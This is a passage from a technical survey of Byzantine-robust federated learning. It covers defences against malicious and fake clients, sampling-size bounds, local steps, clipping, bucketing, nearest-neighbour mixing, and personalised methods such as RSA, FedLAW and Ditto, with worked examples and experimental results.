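With J = 3, for example, each client computes eight gradients and the server multiplies the difference by eight. This happens in one round out of eight, so the multiplier and the probability cancel. Averaged over the coin tosses, the differences for successive values of J add up to the result the server would get if every client computed between T/2 and T gradients in every round. Clients actually compute far fewer. For 10,000 rounds, the published bound is an average of about 20 gradients per client per round, although about one round in a thousand requires 1,024 from each client.

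The step remains noisy, but its systematic error, the part that accumulates, falls to the order of 1/√T.

The multiplier creates a weakness if a client becomes Byzantine partway through a round, for instance because some of its examples are poisoned. DynaBRO therefore checks whether the difference between r_all and r_half is small enough to be explained by noise from honest clients, and falls back on r₁ if it isn't.

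The next table compares how many past rounds or gradients each method depends on. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors, except DynaBRO's.

| Method | Order of the history used | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | T | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) | 316 |
| Client momentum | √T | 100 |
| DynaBRO | log T, on average | 13 |

DynaBRO converges about as fast as client momentum does against fixed attackers, as long as the set of Byzantine clients changes partway through at most about √T of the T rounds (about 100 rounds out of 10,000, ignoring constants). Beyond this limit, the error grows in proportion to the number of such rounds. Changes between rounds don't count towards the limit. This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, in which each client sends only one gradient per round. A DynaBRO client computes many gradients in some rounds, and the server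 can use them to reduce the noise while the Byzantine clients stay the same.

The guarantee requires an honest majority in every round, a fixed limit on the noise, and honest clients with the same kind of data. Dorfman and colleagues say that applying the method directly to clients with differing data gives worse bounds. A version that doesn't take δ as an input tolerates fewer switches and still requires the noise limit.

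In a test on MNIST, eight of 17 clients were Byzantine, and the researchers periodically drew a new random set of attackers. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable even when the set changed every five rounds. Client momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, but with β = 0.9 it still did well when the set changed every 20. On CIFAR-10, clients became Byzantine at random for a fixed time. Momentum with β = 0.9 was slightly better than DynaBRO when about a tenth of the clients were Byzantine at once, and much worse when the share was a third or more and sometimes exceeded half. All the methods used the same total number of gradients. The tests left out the check for switches within a round, so they don't show how well that check works.

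A later paper, *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025), removes the limit on switching by giving the server a small set of trusted examples. The server ignores any gradient that would raise the loss on these examples. The honest and Byzantine sets can then change every round, and only one client needs to be honest. The number of rounds needed is proportional to the total number of clients divided by the number of honest ones, so it is 25 times higher with one honest client out of 25 than with all of them honest. Differences between clients' data and the limited number of trusted examples both leave an error floor.

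### Fake clients and new names

Attackers who can register new clients can change identity without hijacking honest ones. In the example with a limit of 1,740, a client with a shift of 0.3 could leave after 5,000 rounds, when its total is 1,500, and return under a new name with a total of zero. If it kept doing this, the server would never exclude it.

A Sybil attack, in which an attacker uses many fake accounts at once, is just as effective and takes little skill. According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker can simply register several clients that send identical or slightly altered updates. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), fake clients amplify one malicious client's poisoned model, so the attacker doesn't need to take over many real devices.

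*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence that lowers the learning rate of clients whose updates resemble each other, without assuming a maximum number of fake clients. Krum, by contrast, gives better scores to identical vectors. Similarity is weaker evidence of an attack when honest clients have similar data, and an attacker can try to make the fake clients' updates differ.

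Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Szeląg, Chin and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes cryptographic identification to deal with malicious clients that reconnect. Registration is easy for ten hospitals with signed contracts, but with millions of phones, strict identification may discourage users, and an attacker can still buy or steal accounts.

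Some systems limit how many new clients can join per round. With 1,000 honest clients and five new places per round, an attacker who fills every place needs 200 rounds to have as many clients as the honest participants. The limit gives more time to detect an attack but doesn't prevent it.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) describes another approach, in which each new identity must build up a signed public record of gradient computations over a set period. An attacker's influence therefore depends on computing power rather than on the number of accounts. In the experiments, a period of 10% of the training time was more than enough when almost half the participants were Byzantine, and 1% was enough when about 20% were. However, the computations use publicly known batches of data, which federated clients with private data can't provide.

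None of these measures stops an attacker from taking over real, registered clients. The three-client attack on momentum needs no fake accounts, and every client in it could have passed an identity check.

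## Choosing how many clients to sample and how long they train

Attackers can gain a majority in a round by chance, without changing identity, because the server usually samples only some of the clients. A robust rule can combine only what those clients send, so a single round with a Byzantine majority can ruin the model even if most of the population is honest.

### How often a small sample goes wrong

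Suppose 10% of a large population is Byzantine and the server draws 10 clients per round. The chance that five or more of them are Byzantine is about 0.0016. But over 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)^1000, or about 80%. If the server draws a single client per round, the chance of 50 honest draws in a row is about 0.5%.

In *SWB-DM*, Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues (2026) tested standard rules on very small samples. In their hardest setting, the server sampled two of 20 clients per round, 30% of the population was Byzantine, and the attackers reversed their gradients. With two inputs, the version of the median they used returns the smaller value for every parameter. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at exactly 10%, the level of guessing, for all 20 rounds. Krum's guarantee can't hold for two clients, whatever the number of attackers. In round 7, Krum copied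 a corrupted client, and every parameter of the model became infinite or undefined. A version of Krum that first checked the rule's sample-size condition would not run in this setting. Such a check takes little computation and is a useful safeguard for any rule of this kind.

### A sample that is large enough

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients the server should sample. They studied FedRo, which is federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the average. The server samples n̂ clients uniformly at random in each round. After K local steps, each client sends the change in its model. The server combines these changes using a rule that tolerates up to b̂ Byzantine inputs, multiplies the result by a server learning rate and adds it to the global model.

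The designer chooses both n̂ and b̂, and the guarantee fails if any round contains more than b̂ Byzantine clients. With probability at least p, no round does, provided that b̂/n̂ lies between b/n and one half and

n̂ ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(b̂/n̂, b/n).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how surprising it would be for a sample to have a Byzantine share x when the population has a share y:

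D(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

It is zero when the two shares are equal and grows as x moves away from y.

The chance that one round contains b̂ or more Byzantine clients is at most e^(−n̂D), so it falls exponentially as the sample grows. The chance that this happens at least once in T rounds is at most T·e^(−n̂D). Setting this bound equal to the accepted failure probability, 1 − p, and solving for n̂ gives the condition.

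If b/n = 0.1, b̂/n̂ = 0.4, T = 1,000 and p = 0.99, then D = 0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln(2/3), which is about 0.311, and ln(100,000) is about 11.5, so 37 clients per round suffice. This number is the same whether there are a thousand clients in total or ten million, and training for ten times as many rounds raises it only to 45. The condition is also conservative, because with 37 clients and b̂ = 15, the actual chance of exceeding b̂ at least once in 1,000 rounds is about 0.02%, well below the 1% allowed.

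A larger sample lets the designer assume a smaller Byzantine share, and the guaranteed error is proportional to that share. The next table applies the condition to the same example.

| Byzantine share the rule must tolerate (b̂/n̂) | Clients needed per round |
|---|---|
| 40% | 37 |
| 30% | 75 |
| 20% | 260 |
| 15% | 941 |

Going from 37 clients to 260 halves the error bound, but adding another 681 reduces it by only a quarter. The share can't fall below 10% however many clients take part. Allouah and colleagues call this the diminishing return of sampling. They give a threshold (389 clients in this example) beyond which the error is within a constant factor of the best possible. When all clients are honest, by contrast, a larger sample keeps reducing the main error term, which is proportional to 1/√(n̂T).

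They tested the effect of small samples on part of FEMNIST, training for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. Their formula for the smallest workable sample gives 57 clients here at p = 0.99. The test's design partly caused the failures, because the researchers set the whole model to zero whenever the sample contained more than b̂ Byzantine clients. The result therefore shows how often samples exceed that limit, but not how much damage a realistic attacker would do.

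### When attackers choose when to take part

A server can sample only clients that are online, and an attacker may control when their devices are available. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* gives a formula for the effect. If 10% of clients are Byzantine and they are available five times as often as honest ones, they make up 36% of participants on average. A sample of 37 would then contain more than 15 Byzantine clients in about a fifth of all rounds.

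Attackers can also wait for rounds with few participants. In a simulation with 200 clients, 15% of them Byzantine, each client joined a round with a probability of 2%, or about four clients per round. Byzantine clients made up at least a third of the participants in 21% of rounds, even though they joined at random.

Two remedies are to skip any round with too few clients or to store updates until enough have arrived. In a further simulation with a minimum of eight clients, both removed the sudden jumps in error, and storing updates wasted less time. Eight is still a risky minimum, because a group of eight clients from this population is at least half Byzantine about 2% of the time. The condition of Allouah and colleagues is a better way to set the minimum. Neither remedy helps if the attackers' devices are available more often than everyone else's. In that case, the designer has to replace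 b/n with the attackers' share of the available clients.

### How local steps change the error

Local steps can both help and harm robustness. They harm it by making honest clients' models drift apart, because each client moves towards the best model for its own data. Even clients with identical data drift apart if they use different random batches. As the honest updates spread out, malicious updates become harder to tell apart from them.

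Local steps also average out noise. A client's total change after K local steps is roughly the sum of K gradients, so the noise in their average has variance of about σ²/K. Client momentum has a similar effect but needs clients that return often, whereas a phone that takes part only once can still take many local steps.

The client's learning rate determines which effect dominates. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/K, a client moves about as far in each round whatever K is, and the drift stays limited. With suitable learning rates, Allouah and colleagues proved that the error from drift disappears as training goes on, in proportion to T^(−2/3). With a trimmed mean, the remaining error is of order

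(b̂/n̂)(σ²/K + ζ²).

Suppose b̂/n̂ = 0.4, σ² = 1 and ζ² = 0.1. The expression is 0.44 at K = 1, 0.08 at K = 10 and 0.044 at K = 100. It can't fall below 0.04, because local steps don't remove the differences between clients' data. The theorem's constants are large, so these figures show how the bound changes with K, not what error to expect.

The earlier paper *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2021) studied a similar procedure with a more elaborate robust rule. Its error bound, by contrast, grows with K. The bound is of order K(σ² + ζ²), which in the same example rises from 1.1 to 11 to 110, and it stays above zero even when every client is honest. An upper bound that grows with K doesn't prove that the error grows, and the later bound shows that it need not with suitable learning rates.

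Data and Diggavi also assume that fewer than a third of the sampled clients are Byzantine in every round. If the server samples 1,000 of 10 million phones, this is certain only if the entire population contains at most 333 Byzantine phones. Allouah and colleagues instead assume a limit on Byzantine clients in the whole population and accept a small, known chance of failure.

Allouah and colleagues varied the number of local steps, K, from 5 to 35 on FEMNIST, with 30 of 150 clients Byzantine, and on CIFAR-10, with 15 of 150. They used four attacks, including reversed gradients and the small shifts proposed by Baruch and colleagues. More local steps improved accuracy under the stronger attacks on both datasets. But a client that takes 35 steps does seven times as much computation per round as one that takes 5. That extra computation could instead be used for larger batches, which also reduce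 gradient noise, so these tests don't show that local steps are the best use of it.

### Limiting the damage of a Byzantine majority

A server that can't sample enough clients has to withstand rounds in which most of the sampled clients are Byzantine. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) does this by clipping. Its method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, builds on Byz-VR-MARINA, in which clients usually send the difference between their gradients at the new and previous models.

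Differences are easier to clip safely than gradients, because an honest gradient can be long while the model is still poor. If the loss is smooth, the gradient changes at no more than some maximum rate L as the model moves, so after a step of length s, no honest difference is longer than Ls. The server can therefore shorten any difference longer than 2Ls without affecting honest clients, as long as they don't compress their messages. With L = 10 and s = 0.01, honest differences are at most 0.1 long. Even if every sampled client is Byzantine, they can move the server's gradient estimate by only about 0.2, and this limit shrinks as the steps get shorter.

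In an ordinary round, the server samples a small group of clients, clips the gradient differences they send, combines them with the robust rule, and adds the result to its previous gradient estimate. Errors in the estimate persist through these rounds because each round builds on the previous estimate. So in randomly chosen rounds, a much larger group of clients sends full gradients, and the server computes the estimate from scratch.

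Allouah and colleagues object that the method relies on occasional full participation and that its error floor is of order ζ² divided by the probability of a large round. Byz-VR-MARINA has the same weakness, which made its floor 12 times higher in the earlier example.

The aggregation rule can cope without full participation if each round samples enough clients for the rule to withstand every Byzantine client being among them. If 10% of all clients are Byzantine and the rule tolerates up to 40% in a round, sampling a quarter of all clients is enough. That is practical with 20 organisations, but with 10 million phones it means sampling 2.5 million in one round.

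Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression with 15 honest and five Byzantine clients, all holding the same data. The server sampled four clients per round. In the "shift-back" attack, the Byzantine clients behaved honestly until they formed a majority of the sampled clients, which happens in about 3% of rounds, and then pushed the model back towards its starting point. Without clipping, the model stayed near that point. With clipping, the error shrank by a roughly constant factor per round, and training needed less total computation than when every client took part.

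Variance reduction often works poorly for neural networks, so the researchers also tried clipping the difference between each client's momentum and the server's previous result. They then combined the clipped differences with a robust rule, whereas centred clipping averages them. On MNIST, with five of 20 clients Byzantine, none of the rules they tested withstood the shift-back attack without clipping. Under the other attacks, clipping did as well or better. This version has no convergence proof, and its clipping limit is harder to justify because the momentum of an honest client with unusual data can be far from the previous result even when the model has barely moved.

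### Keeping absent clients in the comparison

In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) prevent Byzantine clients from supplying most of the robust rule's inputs. The server stores a momentum vector for every client and applies the rule to all of them in every round, although only the sampled clients send new ones. If five of 25 clients are Byzantine, five of the rule's 25 inputs come from Byzantine clients in every round, even when every sampled client is Byzantine.

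In their algorithm, DeMoA, q is the probability that the server samples a given client, and α is the weight of a new gradient. A round has four steps:

1. The server samples each client independently with probability q.
2. Each sampled client computes a gradient g, updates its momentum by m ← (1 − αq)m + αg, and sends it.
3. For every other client, the server shrinks the stored vector: m ← (1 − αq)m.
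4. The server applies a robust rule to all n vectors and takes a step.

The shrinking balances the occasional additions. With α = 0.1 and q = 0.1, a stored vector loses 1% per round. A client waits ten rounds on average between visits, so its vector shrinks by about 10% and then gains a tenth of a new gradient. If the gradient stays constant, the stored vector therefore equals it on average. The server could instead leave absent clients' vectors unchanged, but Otsuka and colleagues show that this adds variance, because how fast old gradients fade then depends on chance.

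The error floor is of order cδζ², where c is the constant of the robust rule. It doesn't grow when the server samples fewer clients, whereas FedRo's floor depends on b̂/n̂, which is larger than δ. The slowest-shrinking terms are proportional to 1/√(qT), so training with a tenth of the clients in each round takes ten times as many rounds but about the same total number of messages.

The proof assumes that every client takes part in the first round, to fill the store, and that the same clients are Byzantine throughout. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who changes identity and leaves false vectors behind. It also limits the fraction of clients that can be Byzantine. With q = 0.1 and the paper's example value of c = 10, the limit is at best about 0.2% for α = 1 and 1.9% for α = 0.1.

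The experiments far exceeded that limit, with five of 25 clients Byzantine. On CIFAR-10 the server sampled each client with 10% probability, which produces a Byzantine majority in about 7% of rounds. Federated averaging and ordinary client momentum, both using centred clipping as the robust rule, collapsed during the first pass over the data. DeMoA reached the highest final accuracy in most settings across five attacks. The clipped-momentum method of Malinovsky and colleagues usually remained stable but was less accurate, and it sometimes failed when clients' data differed. DeMoA also performed badly with some other aggregation rules, so a designer needs to test the rule and the sampling rate together.

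Stored vectors can be out of date, especially early in training. Saranraj and colleagues tested a related method that stores each client's latest model instead of its momentum. With 500 honest clients, 50 of them sampled per round, a median of the stored models reached only 8.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10 rounds and 20.6% after 40, while plain averaging of the sampled clients reached 30.3% after 10. These results show how slowly a store can fill with useful information, but they don't measure DeMoA itself, which fades old vectors.

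An attacker might also exploit the store, because one false message stays in it for many rounds. DeMoA's guarantee covers such attacks within its limits, but neither group tested an attack designed to target the store.

Storing vectors works best when each client returns often. If a server samples 1,000 of 10 million phones per round, each phone is sampled once every 10,000 rounds on average, and by then its stored vector is largely out of date. Storing a million parameters for every phone would also take about 40 terabytes. A system of that size can instead sample enough clients to make a Byzantine majority very unlikely, provided attackers can't make their own devices available more often than honest ones.

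## Training when clients' data differ

None of the methods so far removes the error caused by differences between honest clients' data, and in general no training method that must produce one model for everyone can. A designer can reduce this error to the lowest possible order, look for a model that suits all honest clients at once, or give each client its own model.

### Why the error floor is unavoidable

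Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, w. Each client's loss is ½(w − a)², which is lowest at w = a. Eight clients have a = 0 and two have a = 1. Two of the ten are Byzantine, but the server doesn't know which.

- **The two clients with a = 1 are Byzantine.** All the honest clients have a = 0, so the best model is w = 0.
- **Two of the clients with a = 0 are Byzantine.** The honest clients are six with a = 0 and two with a = 1, so their average loss is lowest at w = 0.25.

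This is the same ambiguity as in the earlier example of eight zeros and two ones, but it now applies to the whole of training rather than a single use of an aggregation rule. The Byzantine clients invent their data but otherwise follow the procedure exactly, so the messages are identical in both cases. An answer of 0.125 is off by 0.125 in both cases, and any other answer is further off in one of them.

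More rounds, full gradients and records of each client's behaviour don't help, because no client behaves differently in the two cases.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved the general result. For any training method, there are μ-strongly convex problems on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of δζ²/μ, and the squared length of the gradient is at least of order δζ². Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a version with an explicit constant. The excess loss that a method can guarantee is never below

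(1/8μ) · b/(n − 2b) · ζ².

In the example, μ = 1 and ζ² = 0.1875, so the bound is 1/128, which is exactly the excess loss of a model that is wrong by 0.125.

### How differences lower the breakdown point

These bounds assume that the honest gradients' spread never exceeds a fixed ζ², which is false even for simple problems. Suppose one client's loss is ½w² and another's is constant. Their gradients are w and 0, so the spread is w²/4, which has no limit. Allouah and colleagues therefore let the spread grow with the honest clients' average gradient g:

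spread ≤ ζ² + B²‖g‖².

In the two-client example, g = w/2, so ζ² = 0 and B² = 1.

Under this weaker assumption, they proved that no method can guarantee any accuracy unless

δ < 1 / (2 + B²).

When B = 0, this limit is the usual one half. It falls to a third at B² = 1, a fifth at B² = 3 and a tenth at B² = 8.

The proof relies on clients whose losses are almost flat. Suppose six of ten clients have no data that bears on a certain parameter, so their gradients for it are zero. Two of the others have their best value at 0 and two have it at z, and one of these pairs is Byzantine. The six clients' gradients don't help the server choose between 0 and z, and the other four clients are evenly split. Since the attacker can make z arbitrarily large, two Byzantine clients out of ten can cause an unlimited error. The spread of the honest clients' gradients is three times the squared length of their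 average, which gives B² = 3 and a limit of exactly one fifth.

Below the limit, the guaranteed error is still higher than before, because the factor b/(n − 2b) becomes b/(n − (2 + B²)b). With 10% Byzantine clients, this factor rises from 0.125 at B = 0 to 0.2 at B² = 3 and 1 at B² = 7.

This may explain why defences often fail well before half the clients are Byzantine. In one experiment, ten honest clients each held a single class of MNIST digits, and between one and nine Byzantine clients reversed their gradients. The trimmed mean, Krum and both medians failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, even though the server first averaged neighbouring gradients to help these defences. The experiment doesn't establish the true limit, because another method might have tolerated more Byzantine clients.

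Known methods also fall short of the theoretical limit. Gradient descent with a robust rule converges to the floor if κB² < 1. With 10% Byzantine clients, an ideal rule would allow any B² below 8, but the proven bound for the trimmed mean guarantees convergence only for B² below about 1.2. Convergence slows by a factor of 1 − κB², and nobody knows whether a better method could avoid this slowdown.

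### When one model suits everyone

The floor disappears if ζ² = 0 in the weaker assumption, because the honest gradients then become identical as their average approaches zero. This happens when a single model minimises every honest client's loss. No single value of w does this for clients with a = 0 and a = 1, but a model with many more parameters than examples may be able to fit all the honest clients' training data.

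Karimireddy and colleagues proved that client momentum with a robust aggregation rule then converges to a stationary point at the same rate as when all clients have similar data. Honest clients' gradients become more alike during training, which makes attacks easier to detect. The rule must adapt to this shrinking spread, so centred clipping with a fixed radius is unsuitable. The proof also requires B² < 1/(60cδ), where c is the rule's constant. With 10% Byzantine clients, this limit is 1/(6c).

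They consider this condition realistic for large neural networks. The result is helpful for training them, but it concerns only the training loss. Many models can fit the same training data and still give different answers on new inputs.

### Mixing messages before combining them

Where an error floor remains, the aggregation rule determines how close training gets to it. The medians and Krum do badly when no single client is representative, and attackers can exploit this without sending anything unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues introduced the mimic attack, in which all the Byzantine clients copy one honest client's messages. The server can't tell the copies from the original, and the rule gives that client's data far too much influence.

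Their remedy is bucketing, in which the server shuffles the messages, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. In the earlier example, with 500 honest clients at −1, another 500 at +1 and one Byzantine client at +1, the median is +1. With buckets of two, about half the averages are 0, a quarter are −1 and a quarter are +1, so the median is 0.

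Bucketing, which averages inputs in groups of s, divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s, but one Byzantine client corrupts its whole bucket's average. If 10% of the clients are Byzantine, they can corrupt 40% of the averages when buckets hold four inputs. With a suitable s, the squared error of Krum and the geometric median falls to the optimal order, δρ², where δ is the fraction of Byzantine clients and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between honest inputs before bucketing. In practice, buckets of two were often enough.

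The next table gives accuracy on MNIST when each client's data covers only some of the digits. In the tests without attackers, some digits were much rarer than others. Under the mimic attack, five of 25 clients were Byzantine.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, buckets of two | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
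| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The average does well here because copying one client shifts it only slightly. Centred clipping does almost as well because most honest clients still contribute to its result.

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which involves no shuffling. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n − b nearest neighbours, counting the vector itself, and then applies the robust rule. In the example with 1,001 clients, each average covers 1,000 vectors. For a client at −1, these are 500 at −1 and 500 at +1, which average 0. For a client at +1, they are 501 at +1 and 499 at −1, which average 0.002. The median of these averages is 0.002, so mixing reduces the median's error from 1 to 0.002.

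Any two of these averages share at least n − 2b vectors and differ in at most b. When b is small, the honest clients' averages are therefore nearly identical, and even a crude rule can't go far wrong. A Byzantine vector can enter an honest client's average only if it is no further away than the furthest honest vector. Mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most

8b/(n − b) · (κ + 1).

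If κ is bounded, this shrinks in proportion to δ, as does the lower bound that applies to every rule, so mixing is optimal up to a constant factor. Whether mixing improves a rule's guarantee also depends on the constants. With 1% Byzantine clients, mixing cuts the proven coefficient of the geometric median from about 4.1 to 0.41, but with 10%, it raises the coefficient slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4. The trimmed mean is already optimal up to a constant factor, and mixing doesn't improve its guarantee.

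In experiments, mixing helped far more than these figures suggest. Allouah and colleagues trained a model on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and gave the clients very different data. Without attackers, accuracy was 98.0%. The table shows each rule's accuracy under the worst of five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
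| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Bucketing has little margin for error with so few clients. Grouping 17 clients in pairs gives nine buckets, and four Byzantine clients can contaminate four of them. Its guarantee also holds only on average over the shuffles, so an unlucky shuffle can leave the server badly exposed in a particular round. Mixing isn't random, but the server must know b and compare every pair of vectors. Mixing also wasn't best against every attack. Under the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone but only 81.3% with mixing.

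Even with mixing, the worst attack cost 19 points or more, and these figures are the highest accuracy at any point in training.

### Limiting each client's pull

Mixing leaves the training objective unchanged. *RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) changes it by giving every client i its own model wᵢ and tying it to the server's model w₀. Training minimises

Σᵢ (Fᵢ(wᵢ) + λ‖wᵢ − w₀‖₁),

where Fᵢ is the client's loss and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the parameters. The server may also add a regularisation term of its own, left out here. In each round, the clients and the server make these updates:

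- **Client:** wᵢ ← wᵢ − η(gᵢ + λ · sign(wᵢ − w₀))
- **Server:** w₀ ← w₀ − ηλ Σᵢ sign(w₀ − wᵢ)

The sign is +1 for a positive difference and −1 for a negative one. A client that sends −100 therefore pulls each parameter down by ηλ, the same amount as a client whose value is slightly too low. The penalty caps each client's influence, much like the smoothed distance that Farhadkhani and colleagues used.

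λ has to be large enough to bring the honest clients' models together, but a larger λ also lets Byzantine clients move the shared model further. In the example with eight honest clients, six with a = 0 and two with a = 1, the honest clients alone would agree on w = 0.25 only if λ is at least 0.75. At that value, two Byzantine clients that always pull upwards move the shared model to 0.44. In general, the squared error is of order λ²b², so Li and colleagues recommend a λ somewhat below the value that forces full agreement.

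The method doesn't require the server to know how many clients are Byzantine, and it takes little more computation than ordinary training. However, the convergence proof assumes strongly convex losses, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

The main test with differing data used softmax regression on MNIST, with 20 clients and each digit's images divided between two of them. The Byzantine clients copied an honest client. With eight Byzantine clients, four of the ten digits were missing from the honest clients' data, so the best achievable accuracy was about 60%. RSA came close to that, while Krum and both medians failed. The researchers set λ to 0.5 in this test, compared with 0.01 to 0.1 when clients had similar data, and in one case they lowered λ when they added attackers. A designer who doesn't know the attack in advance can't tune λ that way.

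### Learning how much weight each client gets

Another way to change the objective is to let training choose the clients' weights. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, argue that removing suspicious clients and weighting the rest equally can leave some labels underrepresented. Their method, FedLAW, minimises

Σᵢ pᵢFᵢ(w)

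over both the model w and the weights pᵢ. The weights add up to 1, none may exceed a set cap, and at most s of them may be above zero. With s = n − b and a cap of 1/(n − b), training must exclude exactly b clients and treat the others equally. A higher cap lets the weights vary.

A round has five steps:

1. The server broadcasts the model, and each client returns its gradient gᵢ.
2. The server takes a trial step with the current weights and broadcasts the trial model.
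3. Each client returns its loss Fᵢ and its gradient at the trial model. The server computes ḡ, the weighted average of these new gradients.
4. The server changes each weight to pᵢ + β(η⟨gᵢ, ḡ⟩ − Fᵢ), where β is a step size and ⟨gᵢ, ḡ⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. It then keeps the s largest weights and adjusts them to meet the limits.
5. The server returns to the original model and takes the real step with the new weights.

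A client gains weight if its gradient agrees with the others' and loses weight if its loss is high. In the first ten-client example, with s = 8 and equal weights, the objective is lowest when training keeps the eight clients with a = 0, because their loss can reach zero. This is correct if the other two clients are lying, but if they are honest, the method has excluded the only clients with unusual data. The weights can therefore worsen the imbalance that the method aims to correct.

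FedLAW's guarantee requires n ≥ 2b + 2 and assumes that no Byzantine gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The server can approximate this second condition by clipping gradients. The error bound grows with the number of Byzantine clients rather than their fraction. With 80 Byzantine clients out of 200, the bound is more than 30 times the typical distance between honest clients' gradients and their average, so the guarantee is weak at that scale.

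The experimental results look much better. Parsa and colleagues report that FedLAW consistently beat existing methods, especially when clients' data differed greatly and many clients were malicious. On MNIST with ten clients, the malicious clients' weights stayed close to zero while the honest clients' weights soon settled. FedLAW requires a second exchange of messages in every round, although the researchers found that faster convergence can offset much of this extra communication. The method is better suited to hospitals or banks that take part in every round than to phones that take part once.

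### What honest clients with rare data lose

Average accuracy can hide the harm that a defence does to unusual clients. Suppose the two clients with a = 1 are honest, but the server's rule ignores them and the model settles at 0 instead of 0.25. The honest clients' average loss rises only from 0.094 to 0.125, because the loss of the six ordinary clients falls from 0.031 to zero while that of the two unusual clients rises from 0.28 to 0.50.

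The same effect appears in models trained on MNIST without attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues note that a model with 80% to 90% accuracy in these tests has learned only the two or three most common digits. Larger batches don't help when each client holds different digits, but bucketing let models trained with the rules learn some of the rarer ones.

Methods designed to treat clients fairly tend to be vulnerable to false labels, because they give more weight to clients with high losses, and clients with false labels also have high losses. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary federated averaging with TERM, one such method, on the handwritten characters of FEMNIST. When half the clients had false labels, accuracy on honest clients fell from 80.4% to 72.7% with federated averaging and from 80.9% to 56.2% with TERM. The robust rules tested in the paper either failed to protect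 the model or improved average accuracy while making accuracy less even across honest clients.

A server that trains one model for all clients therefore faces a trade-off. If it accepts updates from unusual clients, it exposes everyone to attackers who imitate them. If it rejects those updates, the model works less well for honest clients with unusual data, such as a hospital with rare patients or a phone user who writes in a minority language.

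### A personal model for each client

Personalisation avoids this choice because every honest client can trust its own data. A client with a = 1 can train alone and reach w = 1, whatever the other clients do. The lower bound still applies to a single model that must suit the honest clients on average, but a client with its own model doesn't need that shared model to be right.

Training alone wastes what other clients could teach, however, and a client with few examples may end up with a poor model. Ditto keeps part of that benefit by training two models. The clients and server train a shared model w in the usual way, and each client also trains a personal model v to minimise

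F(v) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖².

When the server selects a client, the client computes its update to the shared model and then takes several steps on its personal model:

v ← v − η(g(v) + λ(v − w)).

At λ = 0 the client learns alone, and as λ grows its model approaches the shared one. Li and colleagues worked out the best λ for a simple problem in which each client estimates its own average from m noisy examples:

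λ = (σ²/m) · n / (nτ² + b(τₐ² − τ²)/(n − 1)).

Here σ² is the variance of the examples, τ² measures how much the honest clients' true averages vary, and τₐ² measures the same for the malicious clients. With ten clients, σ² = 1, m = 10 and τ² = 0.1, the best λ is 1 if every client is honest. If two are malicious and τₐ² = 10.1, the best λ falls to 0.31.

In this simple setting, the same λ gives both the highest accuracy and the most even results across clients. The proof extends to a class of linear regression problems but covers only one kind of label poisoning.

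Unlike RSA's penalty, Ditto's squared penalty doesn't limit how far a ruined shared model can pull a client. If an attacker drives w to −100, the client with a = 1 ends up at −49.5 when λ = 1, and at −3.8 even when λ = 0.05. The client needs either a small λ or a server that protects the shared model with a robust rule.

The next table gives honest clients' average accuracy on FEMNIST. The shared model has no defence, and the percentages in the first column show how many clients are malicious.

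| Attack | Shared model | Training alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| False labels, 50% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| False labels, 80% | 57.4% | 60.7% | 67.2% |
| Random updates, 50% | 70.3% | 62.7% | 70.0% |
| Enlarged malicious updates, 20% | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |

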